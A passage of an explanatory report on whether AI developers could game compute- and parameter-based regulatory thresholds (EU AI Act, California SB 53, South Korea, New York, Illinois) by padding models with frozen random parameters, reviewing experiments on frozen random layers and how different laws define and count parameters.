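# Can AI regulation thresholds be gamed by padding models with frozen random parameters?

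## Parameters, training compute and the legal lines drawn on them

AI laws in the European Union, South Korea and several American states apply some of their requirements only to the largest AI models, usually identified by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Some legal texts also refer to the number of parameters, the stored numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Padding means adding parameters or operations that raise such a count without improving the model.

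A developer could double the parameter count of a one-billion-parameter language model by adding a billion more parameters, setting each to a random value and never letting training change them. The arithmetic would grow too, because the computer must also multiply by the random numbers, but the model would predict text no better. Chatelain, Djeghri and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Number of Trainable Parameters All That Actually Matters?*, tried something close to this on small language models and found that the quality of the predictions depended only on the parameters that training could adjust. If that holds generally, a parameter count can rise without any rise in the ability it is meant to indicate. The question is whether anyone could use that gap to escape a legal threshold.

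### What there is to count

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the tokens into numbers, combines those numbers with its parameters through many multiplications and additions, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. The training program runs through a very large amount of text. At each step, it compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable.

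A trainable parameter is one that the training process in question may change. A frozen random parameter is set to a random value at the start and never changes. Developers also freeze parameters for practical reasons. When they adapt an existing model to a new task, they often freeze most of it and train a small addition. Neither kind of frozen parameter changes during the later training run, but the pretrained ones hold the results of earlier training, so they are not padding.

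Researchers score the result by test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero if that probability was one, about 0.7 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Test loss is the average over a large body of such text, and lower is better.

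A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Chip makers quote speed in operations per second, but the laws base their thresholds on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model.

Size and compute are closely tied. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb that the field still uses. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. That comes to six operations per parameter per token:

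C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^23 FLOP. With the same number of tokens, a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 10^25 FLOP, and one with a trillion parameters takes about 10^26. Legislators and regulators have set thresholds at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

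### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for counting rests on a regularity called a scaling law. Kaplan's group trained language models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and plotted the test loss of each. The loss fell along a smooth curve. For size, the fitted curve was

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is test loss and N_c is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens. The small exponent means slow but steady gains: doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. For compute the exponent was 0.050, so ten times the compute, spent as efficiently as possible, takes about 11 percent off the loss. Each curve holds only while the other ingredients keep pace. A very large model with too little text soon stops improving.

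Parameter count also looked like a fair summary of a model's design, because the model's shape hardly mattered when the count was held constant. Kaplan's group found that varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of forty changed the loss by only a few percent. Somebody who knew the size, the data and the compute could predict the loss without knowing much else. This regularity has lasted, and it extends beyond ordinary text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, credit scaling laws with letting developers predict performance, and they reproduced such laws in models trained only to predict random walks across a network of points.

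These curves give only limited support for a legal threshold, though. They predict average loss on text, while legislators worry about things like whether a model can help somebody build a weapon. Applying the curves to the law also means extrapolating far past the original evidence. By the rule of six, Kaplan's largest model on the standard training schedule took roughly 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the European Union's higher threshold. And the researchers fitted the curves to models that their builders were trying to make good, none of which was padded.

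Compute appeals to legislators mostly for practical reasons. A developer has to plan and pay for it, so the figure is roughly known before the model exists and can be tested. In California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, the legislature says it wants to follow the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). When the state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must also consider practical questions: whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's larger purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. To do that, the state first needs an easy way to decide whom to ask.

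In *Explaining frontier model*, Rijo (2026) states the common view that compute is "easy to count and hard to fake". It is reasonable to call compute easy to count, at least compared with measuring capability directly, but padding challenges the claim that it is hard to fake.

### The lines as they stand in December 2026

| Instrument | Line | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, a presumption that the provider can contest | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement with fines since 2 August 2026 |
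| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, indicative and not binding | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, summary of training content | Same dates |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large developers, also a published safety framework and risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |
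| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 FLOP, together with further criteria | Risk identification, assessment, mitigation and management | In force since 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
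| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The two European lines differ in legal weight. The higher one is in the AI Act itself, while the lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help a company work out whether its model is "general-purpose". In its published answers about the guidelines, the Commission ties the lower line, 10^23 FLOP, to the compute developers typically use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. It applies the line to models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text, but accepts that a model above the line may be too narrow to qualify and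 one below it may be general enough.

The AI Act targets models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and even its higher line, 10^25 FLOP, only creates a presumption that a model qualifies. A provider that crosses the line may try to persuade the Commission that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, and the Commission can designate a model that never reached it. California's definition allows neither. A model that meets the law's description of a foundation model (broad training data, general output, adaptable to many tasks) becomes a "frontier model" once its training passes 10^26 operations, whatever its capabilities. A false count from padding would therefore do more damage under California's law than under the AI Act.

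The European Union amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change its compute thresholds. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. Its main effect, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), was to postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what a system is for, with many of those duties moving from August 2026 to December 2027. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists the chapter on these models as applying from August 2025, with enforcement starting in August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the chapter began to apply have until August 2027 to comply.

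Enforcement makes the European thresholds matter. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a provider solely for refusing a request for information. The thresholds affect a modest number of companies. Rijo cites the research group Epoch AI, which by June 2025 had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, with far fewer above 10^26.

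The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists three criteria for the law's safety duties: 10^26 FLOP, the use of state-of-the-art technology, and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. On that reading, a high FLOP count alone would not bring a model under those duties.

New York and Illinois have enacted thresholds, but neither law binds developers yet. New York's S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026) adopts California's definition of a frontier model and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a single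 template that forms a de facto national standard. All three add the revenue test, and padding a model does not change its developer's revenue. The federal government has opposed state rules of this kind (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*), so the template may not last in its present form.

Some better-known thresholds have been revoked, vetoed or replaced. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered models above 10^26 operations that also cost more than $100 million to train, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act originally had the same two tests, but lawmakers replaced them with those in California's later law, according to MultiState's *New York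 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The remaining thresholds could also change. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust its threshold when changes in technology make that necessary, and California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027.

### The argument for worrying about padding

Every threshold in the table is fixed, meaning that duties apply above a set number. Regulators also use relative thresholds, which compare one model's count with another's. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Padding could in principle matter for either kind of threshold. It is a workable way around a law only if five conditions all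 hold for the same law and the same developer.

1. *Padding leaves capability unchanged.* If the extra parameters made the model better, the higher count would be accurate and there would be no trick. The frozen-parameter experiment supports this premise for test loss in small language models, which is narrower than capability in general.

2. *The law counts padding.* A definition limited to parameters that training adjusts would leave frozen random ones out. Most of the current laws count operations instead, and multiplying by a random number is an operation like any other, so a good deal depends on how each text describes the computing it wants included.

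3. *The changed count benefits someone.* This is where the idea first runs into trouble. Fixed thresholds put duties on models above the line, and padding pushes a model up. A developer hoping to avoid the EU's 10^25 line or California's 10^26 would be paying to get closer to it. Somebody has to gain from a larger number, and the likeliest place to look is a relative threshold: if the original model's count is inflated, one-third of it is a larger allowance for whoever modifies the model next.

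4. *The benefit exceeds the cost.* Random parameters take up memory, and the operations they add use chips, electricity and time during training. Unless the developer strips them out before release, they slow the model down again whenever a customer uses it. Against that stands the price of compliance, which for most of these laws means documents, tests, incident reports and, in Illinois, an auditor.

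5. *The regulator cannot tell.* A large block of numbers that never changed during training is a conspicuous thing to anyone who can compare the model before and after. The Commission has had the power to demand information and evaluate models since August 2026. California depends much more on what developers publish and report about themselves.

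## The experiment with frozen random parameters, and how far its result reaches

The first of the five conditions, that padding leaves capability unchanged, rests largely on one short paper by Chatelain and colleagues, who had hoped for the opposite result. They wanted to train larger language models for less money. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, had taken several thousand petaflop-days of computing (one petaflop-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP), and model sizes had hardly grown since. Scaling laws tied lower loss to more parameters, so the researchers asked whether they could use some parameters that required less computing. They described this as an attempt to "cheat" the scaling laws.

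Parameters that nobody trains are the cheapest to add. Most of the team worked at LightOn, a French company that had developed an optical processor suited to multiplying by random matrices, so a model that was half random numbers might have run partly on that processor at very little cost. The team called the added parameters "doping". If the idea had worked, they would have improved the model and so would not have been padding.

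### How they built the padded models

The team used transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and an ordinary layer has two parts. The attention part combines information from different tokens in the text. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's numbers separately. If d numbers represent each token, the attention part has about 4d² parameters and the MLP about 8d², or about 12d² per layer.

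Chatelain's group alternated ordinary trainable layers with frozen random ones, keeping the first and last layers trainable. A frozen layer had no attention, only an MLP. To make up the size, they widened the inside of that MLP from 4d to 6d. It has two matrices of d × 6d parameters each, so a frozen layer also holds 12d². That comes to 7.1 million parameters per layer in the smaller models, where d is 768, and 12.6 million in the larger ones, where d is 1,024. Multiplying by the number of layers gives the size of each padded model:

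| Padded model | Layers (trainable + frozen) | Trainable parameters | Frozen random parameters | Unpadded model with the same trainable count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doped XSmall | 3 + 2 | 21 million | 14 million | XXSmall |
| Doped Small | 6 + 5 | 42 million | 35 million | XSmall |
| Doped Medium | 12 + 11 | 151 million | 138 million | none |

These counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. The team also trained two larger unpadded models, Small with 85 million parameters and Medium with 302 million.

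The clearest case is Doped Small, which is the XSmall model with five frozen random layers inserted between its six trainable ones, for a total of 78 million parameters. It should have performed almost as well as Small if frozen parameters contributed as much as trained ones, and like XSmall if they contributed nothing.

The team trained every model on up to 32 billion tokens of French web pages and measured test loss on French Wikipedia. They first checked that their unpadded models followed the usual kind of scaling law. Loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.041, so ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 9 percent. Earlier researchers, using a different dataset in another language, had found an exponent of −0.048.

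### The same runs at two prices

To plot loss against compute, the team had to decide how much compute to count for each frozen parameter. In their software, a frozen parameter used two thirds as much compute as a trainable one, because the computer skipped the work of updating it. By that count, the padded models did clearly worse than unpadded models that used the same compute. Doped Small needed about 56 percent more operations per token than XSmall.

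The team then redrew the graph on the assumption that frozen parameters require no compute, as might be the case on ideal hardware. The padded models' curves now fell on top of those of unpadded models with the same number of trainable parameters. Changing how compute is counted only moves a curve sideways and does not change the loss a model reached, so both graphs show that Doped Small learned like XSmall and gained nothing from its extra 35 million parameters. Chatelain and colleagues called frozen parameters "effectively useless for pre-training", meaning the main training run on general text. Under a law that counts operations, the padding would add 56 percent to the count without improving test loss.

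A second test reduced the number of trainable parameters. An ordinary linear layer multiplies n numbers by an n × n grid of trainable parameters. The team replaced these grids with a method called adaptive FastFood, which mixes the numbers in a fixed pattern and trains only three lists of n multipliers. With n at about 1,000, this cuts a million trainable parameters to about three thousand, though every input can still affect every output. The researchers had expected loss to depend on the number of parameters in the original grids, but a model meant to imitate Small performed like XSmall, which had a similar number of trainable parameters. A milder version, which kept about a quarter of the parameters in each MLP, also performed like an ordinary model with the same trainable count, though the two differed in depth and width.

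The second test supports the broader idea that trainable parameters are the ones that predict loss. It does not test padding, because the imitated parameters are not actually in the model and would not raise any parameter count.

### How small the experiment was

*Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (2022) cites the paper as a six-page contribution to a 2021 workshop called *I (Still) Can't Believe It's Not Better!* Training the paper's largest model on all 32 billion tokens would have taken about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP. The European Union's lower threshold is about 1,700 times higher, and its systemic-risk threshold is about 170,000 times higher.

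Only two of the three padded models could be compared with an unpadded model of exactly the same trainable size. The largest, Doped Medium, had a trainable size between those of Small and Medium, so the evidence for it is that it fitted the general trend. The team tested one kind of frozen layer, in one arrangement, and frozen parameters never made up more than 48 percent of a model. Raising a parameter count tenfold would require nine frozen parameters for every trained one, far more than the experiment tested.

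The experiment's precision is also limited. By the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, growing a model from 42 million to 78 million trained parameters should lower its loss by about 4.5 percent, which would be visible on a graph. If the added parameters were frozen and each were worth a tenth of a trained one, the loss would fall by only about 0.6 percent. Chatelain's group could easily have missed an effect that small, since they published curves with no table of final losses and no repeated runs. Their data roughly support the claim that frozen parameters add much less than trained ones would, but are too imprecise to show that they add nothing.

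They also measured only loss. No padded model answered questions, wrote code or did any other task.

### Two results that contradict the strict claim

A year earlier, Shen, Baevski and colleagues (2020) had reported favorable results from almost the same experiment in *Reservoir Transformers*. They also placed frozen random layers between trained ones, and they compared models with the same number of trained layers. On a small German-to-English translation task, a model with six trained layers in its encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) scored 34.52 on BLEU, which rates how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding two frozen random layers raised the score to 34.80, while adding two trained layers instead raised it only to 34.59.

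On a larger English-to-German task, four frozen layers without attention, much like those in the 2021 experiment, raised a twelve-layer model's score from 24.46 to 24.65. The group also trained language models to predict text one character at a time, and those with frozen layers had lower loss at every depth except the greatest, 64 layers.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that frozen random parameters have no effect on loss. But the effects are small, and larger models were not reliably better in the German-to-English task, where a fully trained encoder with twelve layers did slightly worse than one with six. That task had only 129,000 training sentences, so the models went over them many times. Random layers may add a little noise that helps keep a model from memorising a small dataset. Chatelain's models went over their text at most once, so they were less likely to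 memorise it. This explanation is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

The amount of padding also differed. Frozen parameters made up about 14 percent of the German-to-English model and 10 percent of the English-to-German one, compared with 40 to 48 percent of the 2021 models. Shen and colleagues also found diminishing returns when they applied random layers repeatedly. A few random layers may help somewhat, but that is weak evidence that a great many would.

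One of their findings is more worrying. When they trained versions of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, freezing some layers made little difference to how well it predicted those words. Yet after further training on two language-understanding tasks, the versions with frozen layers did better at every depth. Anyone measuring only the loss would have missed this improvement.

The other contradiction comes from the attention mechanism, where the query and key weights determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze both sets of weights at random values in small models and trained the rest. The loss on educational web text rose only from 3.05 to 3.16. They also built a model that mixed tokens in a fixed random pattern regardless of the text, and its loss was 4.08.

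The two frozen designs have almost the same number of trainable parameters, but their losses differ by 0.92. So the number of trainable parameters cannot be all that matters, at least across different designs, which answers the question in the 2021 paper's title. Random query and key weights contribute to the model's performance because their output depends on the text and the trained parts around them can adapt to that output.

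This is still far from showing that padding improves a model. Dong and colleagues left necessary parts of a model untrained, which made it worse, rather than adding random parts to a complete model. Their memorisation test is even evidence against a benefit from padding. A fully trained model stored about 3.0 bits of information per trainable parameter, while one with frozen MLPs stored 1.1, so the frozen MLPs did not help the remaining parameters store more.

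### Random weights as raw material

Other researchers have obtained striking results from random parameters, but these results don't contradict the 2021 finding. They show that random weights can be useful once something else has been fitted to them.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings and left every layer between them random. When wide enough, these models reached perfect accuracy on four tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether brackets balance. A random network evidently contains useful computations that trained embeddings can use.

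Language was much harder. On a collection of simple children's stories, a partly frozen model with about 10 million trainable parameters reached a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model with 0.7 million. Another fully trained model reached 1.35. In the comparison closest to padding, models with four random layers did worse than models with two, although at the width in question the two extra layers add about six million frozen random parameters.

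Dong and colleagues later offered a reason. As more ordinary random layers are added, the model's internal representations of different tokens become more alike, which leaves the trained parts less information to use. On ten-digit addition, a model of this type scored 100 percent with two random layers and 24 percent with eight. Heavy padding with such layers may therefore make a model worse, unless the developer designs the padding carefully.

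A different line of work leaves the random values alone and chooses which of them to use. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) showed that, in image recognition, as a random network grows, some subset of its connections performs about as well as a trained network. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to translation, reusing one random layer throughout the model with a different selection of its weights each time. With embeddings taken from a trained model and twice the usual width, the model reached 98 percent of a trained model's score on a small task and 92 percent on a larger one. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) proves that good subsets exist in random transformers.

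Someone has to find the useful subset of random parameters, so this result doesn't prove that a block of them holds hidden capability. In the translation experiments, training gave every random weight a score and kept the half with the highest scores, so it adjusted as many numbers as ordinary training does. Padding corresponds to keeping all the random weights, and when the researchers kept nearly all of them, with little or no selection, the results were among the worst they recorded.

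The newest theoretical result is similar. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of reasonably smooth ones, if a "soft prompt" is put in front of the input. A soft prompt is a series of specially calculated lists of numbers that need not correspond to words. Each list encodes one known example of the function, and the random layer estimates a new value by averaging the examples, counting nearby ones more heavily. Greater accuracy requires a longer prompt. All the information about the function is in the prompt, and the random weights only supply the averaging. The theorem concerns mathematical functions, so little can be concluded from it about language, and nothing about whether more random weights would make a trained model better.

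### Evidence from larger models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 comparison at a larger scale. Two papers from this year come near it.

*Bi-Phase Training* (Gurung and Campbell, 2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 100 billion tokens, with only about a third of the parameters trainable at any moment. After 100 billion tokens, the average score across a set of tasks was 52.8, against 54.3 for ordinary training. At first sight, this result seems to refute the idea that loss depends on the trainable count, since training half a billion parameters at a time scored nearly as well as training all 1.5 billion.

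The frozen weights, however, start out random but do not stay that way. The method trains small additions, periodically merges them into the frozen weights, and then starts on new ones. By the end of the run, training has changed much of the "frozen" part. The result shows that counting trainable parameters at a single moment can be misleading, but it is not evidence about parameters that never change.

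*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) used a frozen layer from Google's language model Gemma 4 31B. The layer has 488 million parameters, more than three times as many as the frozen part of Doped Medium. Bektursun connected it to small trainable parts and trained those to control a simulated robot that moves cubes. The system succeeded 60 percent of the time with the weights Gemma had learned from text, and about 1 percent of the time with random weights in a layer of the same shape.

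The 60 percent is an unreliable average of three runs, one of which failed completely, but the random version failed in all of its runs. So hundreds of millions of frozen random parameters can be close to useless, while frozen pretrained ones can be very useful. But the task was robot control, and everything had to pass through the random layer in the middle of the system, whereas a developer who pads a language model would leave the trained layers in place.

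### What the first condition needs

The translation and character-prediction results are direct evidence against a general rule that frozen random parameters add nothing, and the attention results show that the number of trainable parameters alone cannot predict loss across designs. The argument about padding does not depend on such a rule, because a parameter count misleads whenever the extra parameters add far less than the same number of trained parameters would.

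Suppose a developer doubled a model's parameter count by adding random parameters, and this lowered the loss by half a percent. The curve from Kaplan and colleagues predicts a 5 percent reduction when the added parameters are trained. The model would be very slightly better, but its count would still be badly inflated. Nothing in the later research suggests that large amounts of random padding come close to a 5 percent reduction in a language model that already has plenty of training text.

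The developer also chooses the design. In the experiments where random layers were useful, the researchers chose the layers' positions and starting values carefully so that they would help. A developer who wanted only a higher parameter count could design them not to help. In the extreme case, the program could multiply the random block's output by zero before adding it to the rest, and the model would give exactly the same answers as before. No experiment is needed to establish that, but the 2021 paper shows that even ordinary-looking layers, connected in a normal way, can add parameters without improving the model.

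We have decent reason to expect the same result in much larger models. As Shen and colleagues point out, a computer can regenerate a frozen random layer from its seed, the single number that starts the random-number generator. A billion such parameters therefore hold no more information about the world than that one number, and the model can store what it learns only in the parts that training changes. Random layers can still perform useful computation on the output of the trained parts, so their effect may not be exactly zero.

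So the first condition holds. The evidence is good for test loss in small language models and supports reasonable confidence beyond them. It is weakest for performance on actual tasks, where the RoBERTa result raises some doubt. Comparing a padded and an unpadded model of about a billion parameters, on tasks as well as loss, would remove much of that doubt. Gurung and Campbell, two researchers at Purdue University, trained models of that size this year, so a university could easily run the comparison.

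## What counts as a parameter

Padding can help game a threshold only if the added parameters count toward it. European and American officials have written parameter counts into several texts, nearly always without saying whether the parameters must be trained. On a plain reading, frozen random parameters therefore count like any others. This matters less than it might, because none of these texts imposes duties based on a parameter count alone.

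### The legal texts

The best-known figure is in Recital 98 of the EU AI Act. Under this recital, models "should be considered to display significant generality" if they have "at least a billion of parameters" and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, such as predicting the next word of a text. Courts use recitals, which introduce an EU law, to interpret its articles, but recitals impose no duties by themselves. The binding definition of a general-purpose model contains no number and depends on whether the model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A padded model that can do very little would not meet this definition, even with 200 billion parameters.

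Annex XIII, which has more force, lists the criteria that the Commission must consider before it designates a model as posing systemic risk. The first is "the number of parameters of the model", followed by the training data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. The annex gives no minimum number of parameters, and Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". Padding could therefore make designation slightly more likely, but it is unlikely to decide the outcome by itself.

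Providers must also report the number of parameters. Annex XII requires them to give "the architecture and number of parameters" to companies that build on their model. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists the same item among the documents that regulators can request. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice, has a field for the "total number of parameters", to at least two significant figures. That number goes to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, while national authorities and customers get only a range, such as 5 to 15 billion. The form has no field for the number of parameters changed during training, but it has one for the name of any existing model that the new one modifies.

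Article 3 of the AI Act defines training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters", and validation data partly as data for tuning its "non-learnable parameters". The latter are presumably settings that developers choose, such as how strongly each training step adjusts the model. A frozen random parameter matches neither description well, since nobody fits or tunes it. Because Annex XIII uses the word "parameters" without an adjective, a lawyer could argue that it includes every kind. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union could settle that question.

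President Biden's now-revoked order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), used a higher figure. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as having "at least tens of billions of parameters", broad training data and strong performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk. It also defined a "model weight" as a numerical parameter that "helps determine the model's outputs". Most frozen random parameters would qualify because they affect the output, even if they don't improve it, but those in a block whose output the program multiplies by zero would not.

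The parameter figure had little effect in practice. Until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions, the reporting duty depended instead on a threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump's 2026 order, number 14409, has some similar provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But under that order, the government is to identify "covered frontier models" through classified tests of their cyber capabilities, as JURIST reported in *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

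The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bring back a parameter count. It defines a foundation model as one that, among other things, "generally contains at least 1,000,000,000 parameters". The bill doesn't define "parameter", and the word "generally" leaves it unclear whether a smaller model could qualify. A company would have to publish information only if its model also met one of four tests: risky capabilities, more than ten million monthly users, more than ten million monthly downloads, or more than 10^26 operations of training. LegiScan (2026), a service that tracks legislation, lists no action since 26 March 2026, when the sponsors introduced the bill and the House sent it to committee.

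California came closest to excluding frozen random parameters. Its SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter "adjusted through training". But that definition doesn't affect which models the law covers, because the law's threshold is measured in operations, not parameters.

### Total, trainable, active and shared

The total parameter count includes every parameter in the model, whether trained, frozen or unused, while the trainable count leaves out the frozen ones.

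Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a single token. A mixture-of-experts model has fewer active parameters than total parameters because some layers hold several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A shared parameter is one stored number that the model uses in more than one place. People might count it either once or once for each place.

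Engineers already count parameters in different ways when they estimate how much compute training will take. *Repurposing Language Models into Embedding Models* (Ziarko, Jiang et al., 2024) gives three counts: the parameters that the model uses to process a token, those through which the training program traces errors backwards, and those that it updates. In ordinary training the three counts are equal, so the word "parameters" is unambiguous.

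For unusual designs, the counts can differ enormously. The models in this table are hypothetical, and their sizes are in billions of parameters. The last column is a rough judgement of which ordinary model each should match in ability.

| Model | Total | Trainable | Active | Ordinary model of similar ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion trained parameters plus 1 billion frozen random ones | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
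| 70 billion frozen pretrained parameters plus a small trained adapter | 70.3 | 0.3 | 70.3 | 70 |
| An 84-billion mixture-of-experts model plus 80 billion in experts that it never uses | 164 | 164 | 24 | The same model without the unused experts |
| One 1-billion block that the model uses 24 times in a row | 1 | 1 | 1 | Between 1 and 24 |
| A 1-billion model with each grid of parameters split into two much larger ones | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

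No column of counts matches the last column in every row. The trainable count works for frozen random layers, as the 2021 experiment suggests it should, but it is far off for the adapter.

### Frozen parameters that hold earlier training

An adapter is a small set of new parameters that a developer trains while keeping an existing model frozen. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, a large grid of parameters W stays fixed, and the model uses W + AB in its place, where A and B are two narrow grids. Suppose W is 8,192 by 8,192, which is about 67 million parameters. If A is 8,192 by 16 and B is 16 by 8,192, they have about 262,000 parameters together, or 0.4 percent as many as W. An adapter of this kind for a 70-billion-parameter model has roughly 0.3 billion trainable parameters.

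The adapted model is more capable than an ordinary model with 0.3 billion parameters because it still has everything the original developer trained into the other 70 billion. A law that counted only the parameters trainable in the latest run would make a very capable model look tiny, which is a much more useful loophole than padding.

The trainable count also depends on how the developer stores the adapter. A developer can multiply A by B, add the result to W and store only the sum. The model behaves as before, but it no longer has a separate adapter, and the developer's own training has now changed nearly all the parameters in the adapted grids. California's phrase "adjusted through training" works better for adapters if courts read it to include training by anyone at any time, because the 70 billion parameters then count both before and after the developer merges the adapter.

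Ziarko and colleagues provide some evidence of how useful frozen pretrained parameters can be. They turned language models into text embedding models, which convert a passage into a list of numbers that software can use to compare passages by meaning. With a one-billion-parameter model, they got the best results at nearly every computing budget by freezing 50 to 70 percent of its blocks. The frozen blocks already processed text well, and not training them left more computing power for training on additional data. Bektursun's robot experiment is the sharper comparison, because the random version of Gemma's frozen layer was nearly useless.

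Parameter counts can become confusing even for a very small model. Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026) built one for *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* to study how quickly a language model stops benefiting from more text. They took the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, removed the MLPs and kept a single attention layer. They copied GPT-2's embedding table, froze it, and trained the attention layer on up to 134 million tokens of news articles.

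The team gives the model's size as 79,556,352 parameters, of which 2,361,600 are trainable and the other 77,194,752 are not. GPT-2's token table has 50,257 rows, one for each token, with 768 numbers in each row. That makes 38,597,376 parameters, exactly half of the non-trainable ones. GPT-2 uses this table both to turn tokens into numbers and to turn numbers back into predictions, so the published total appears to count one shared table twice. If the table is counted once, the model has about 41 million parameters.

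The model's size can therefore reasonably be given as 80 million, 41 million or 2.4 million parameters, and the choice affects the results. To check whether they had enough training text, the researchers divided the number of tokens by the trainable count of 2.4 million and got 57 tokens per parameter, well above the usual rule of thumb of about 20. Dividing by 41 million gives about 3. But when they compared their model with the scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues, they used a size of 40 million, for which the formula predicts a test loss of 3.46. With 2.4 million, it predicts about 3.81.

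The trainable count leaves out the embedding table, which all of the model's predictions depend on. OpenAI's earlier training shaped that table, and the attention layer only had to learn how to use it. When Wiegand's group tried training the embeddings as well, the model quickly overfitted, meaning it learned the training articles too closely to do well on new ones. They did not try a frozen random table, so their study illustrates the value of pretrained parameters but does not measure it. The rule that only trainable parameters matter was reasonable for the 2021 models, whose frozen parameters were all random, but it fails when frozen parameters hold the results of earlier training.

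### Unused experts and reused blocks

A parameter can be trainable without ever being trained, as with unused experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Suppose a model has eight equal-sized experts totalling 80 billion parameters, plus 4 billion parameters that every token uses, and the router picks two experts per token. The model has 84 billion parameters in total, of which 24 billion are active for each token. The developer then adds eight more experts of the same size and sets the router never to pick them.

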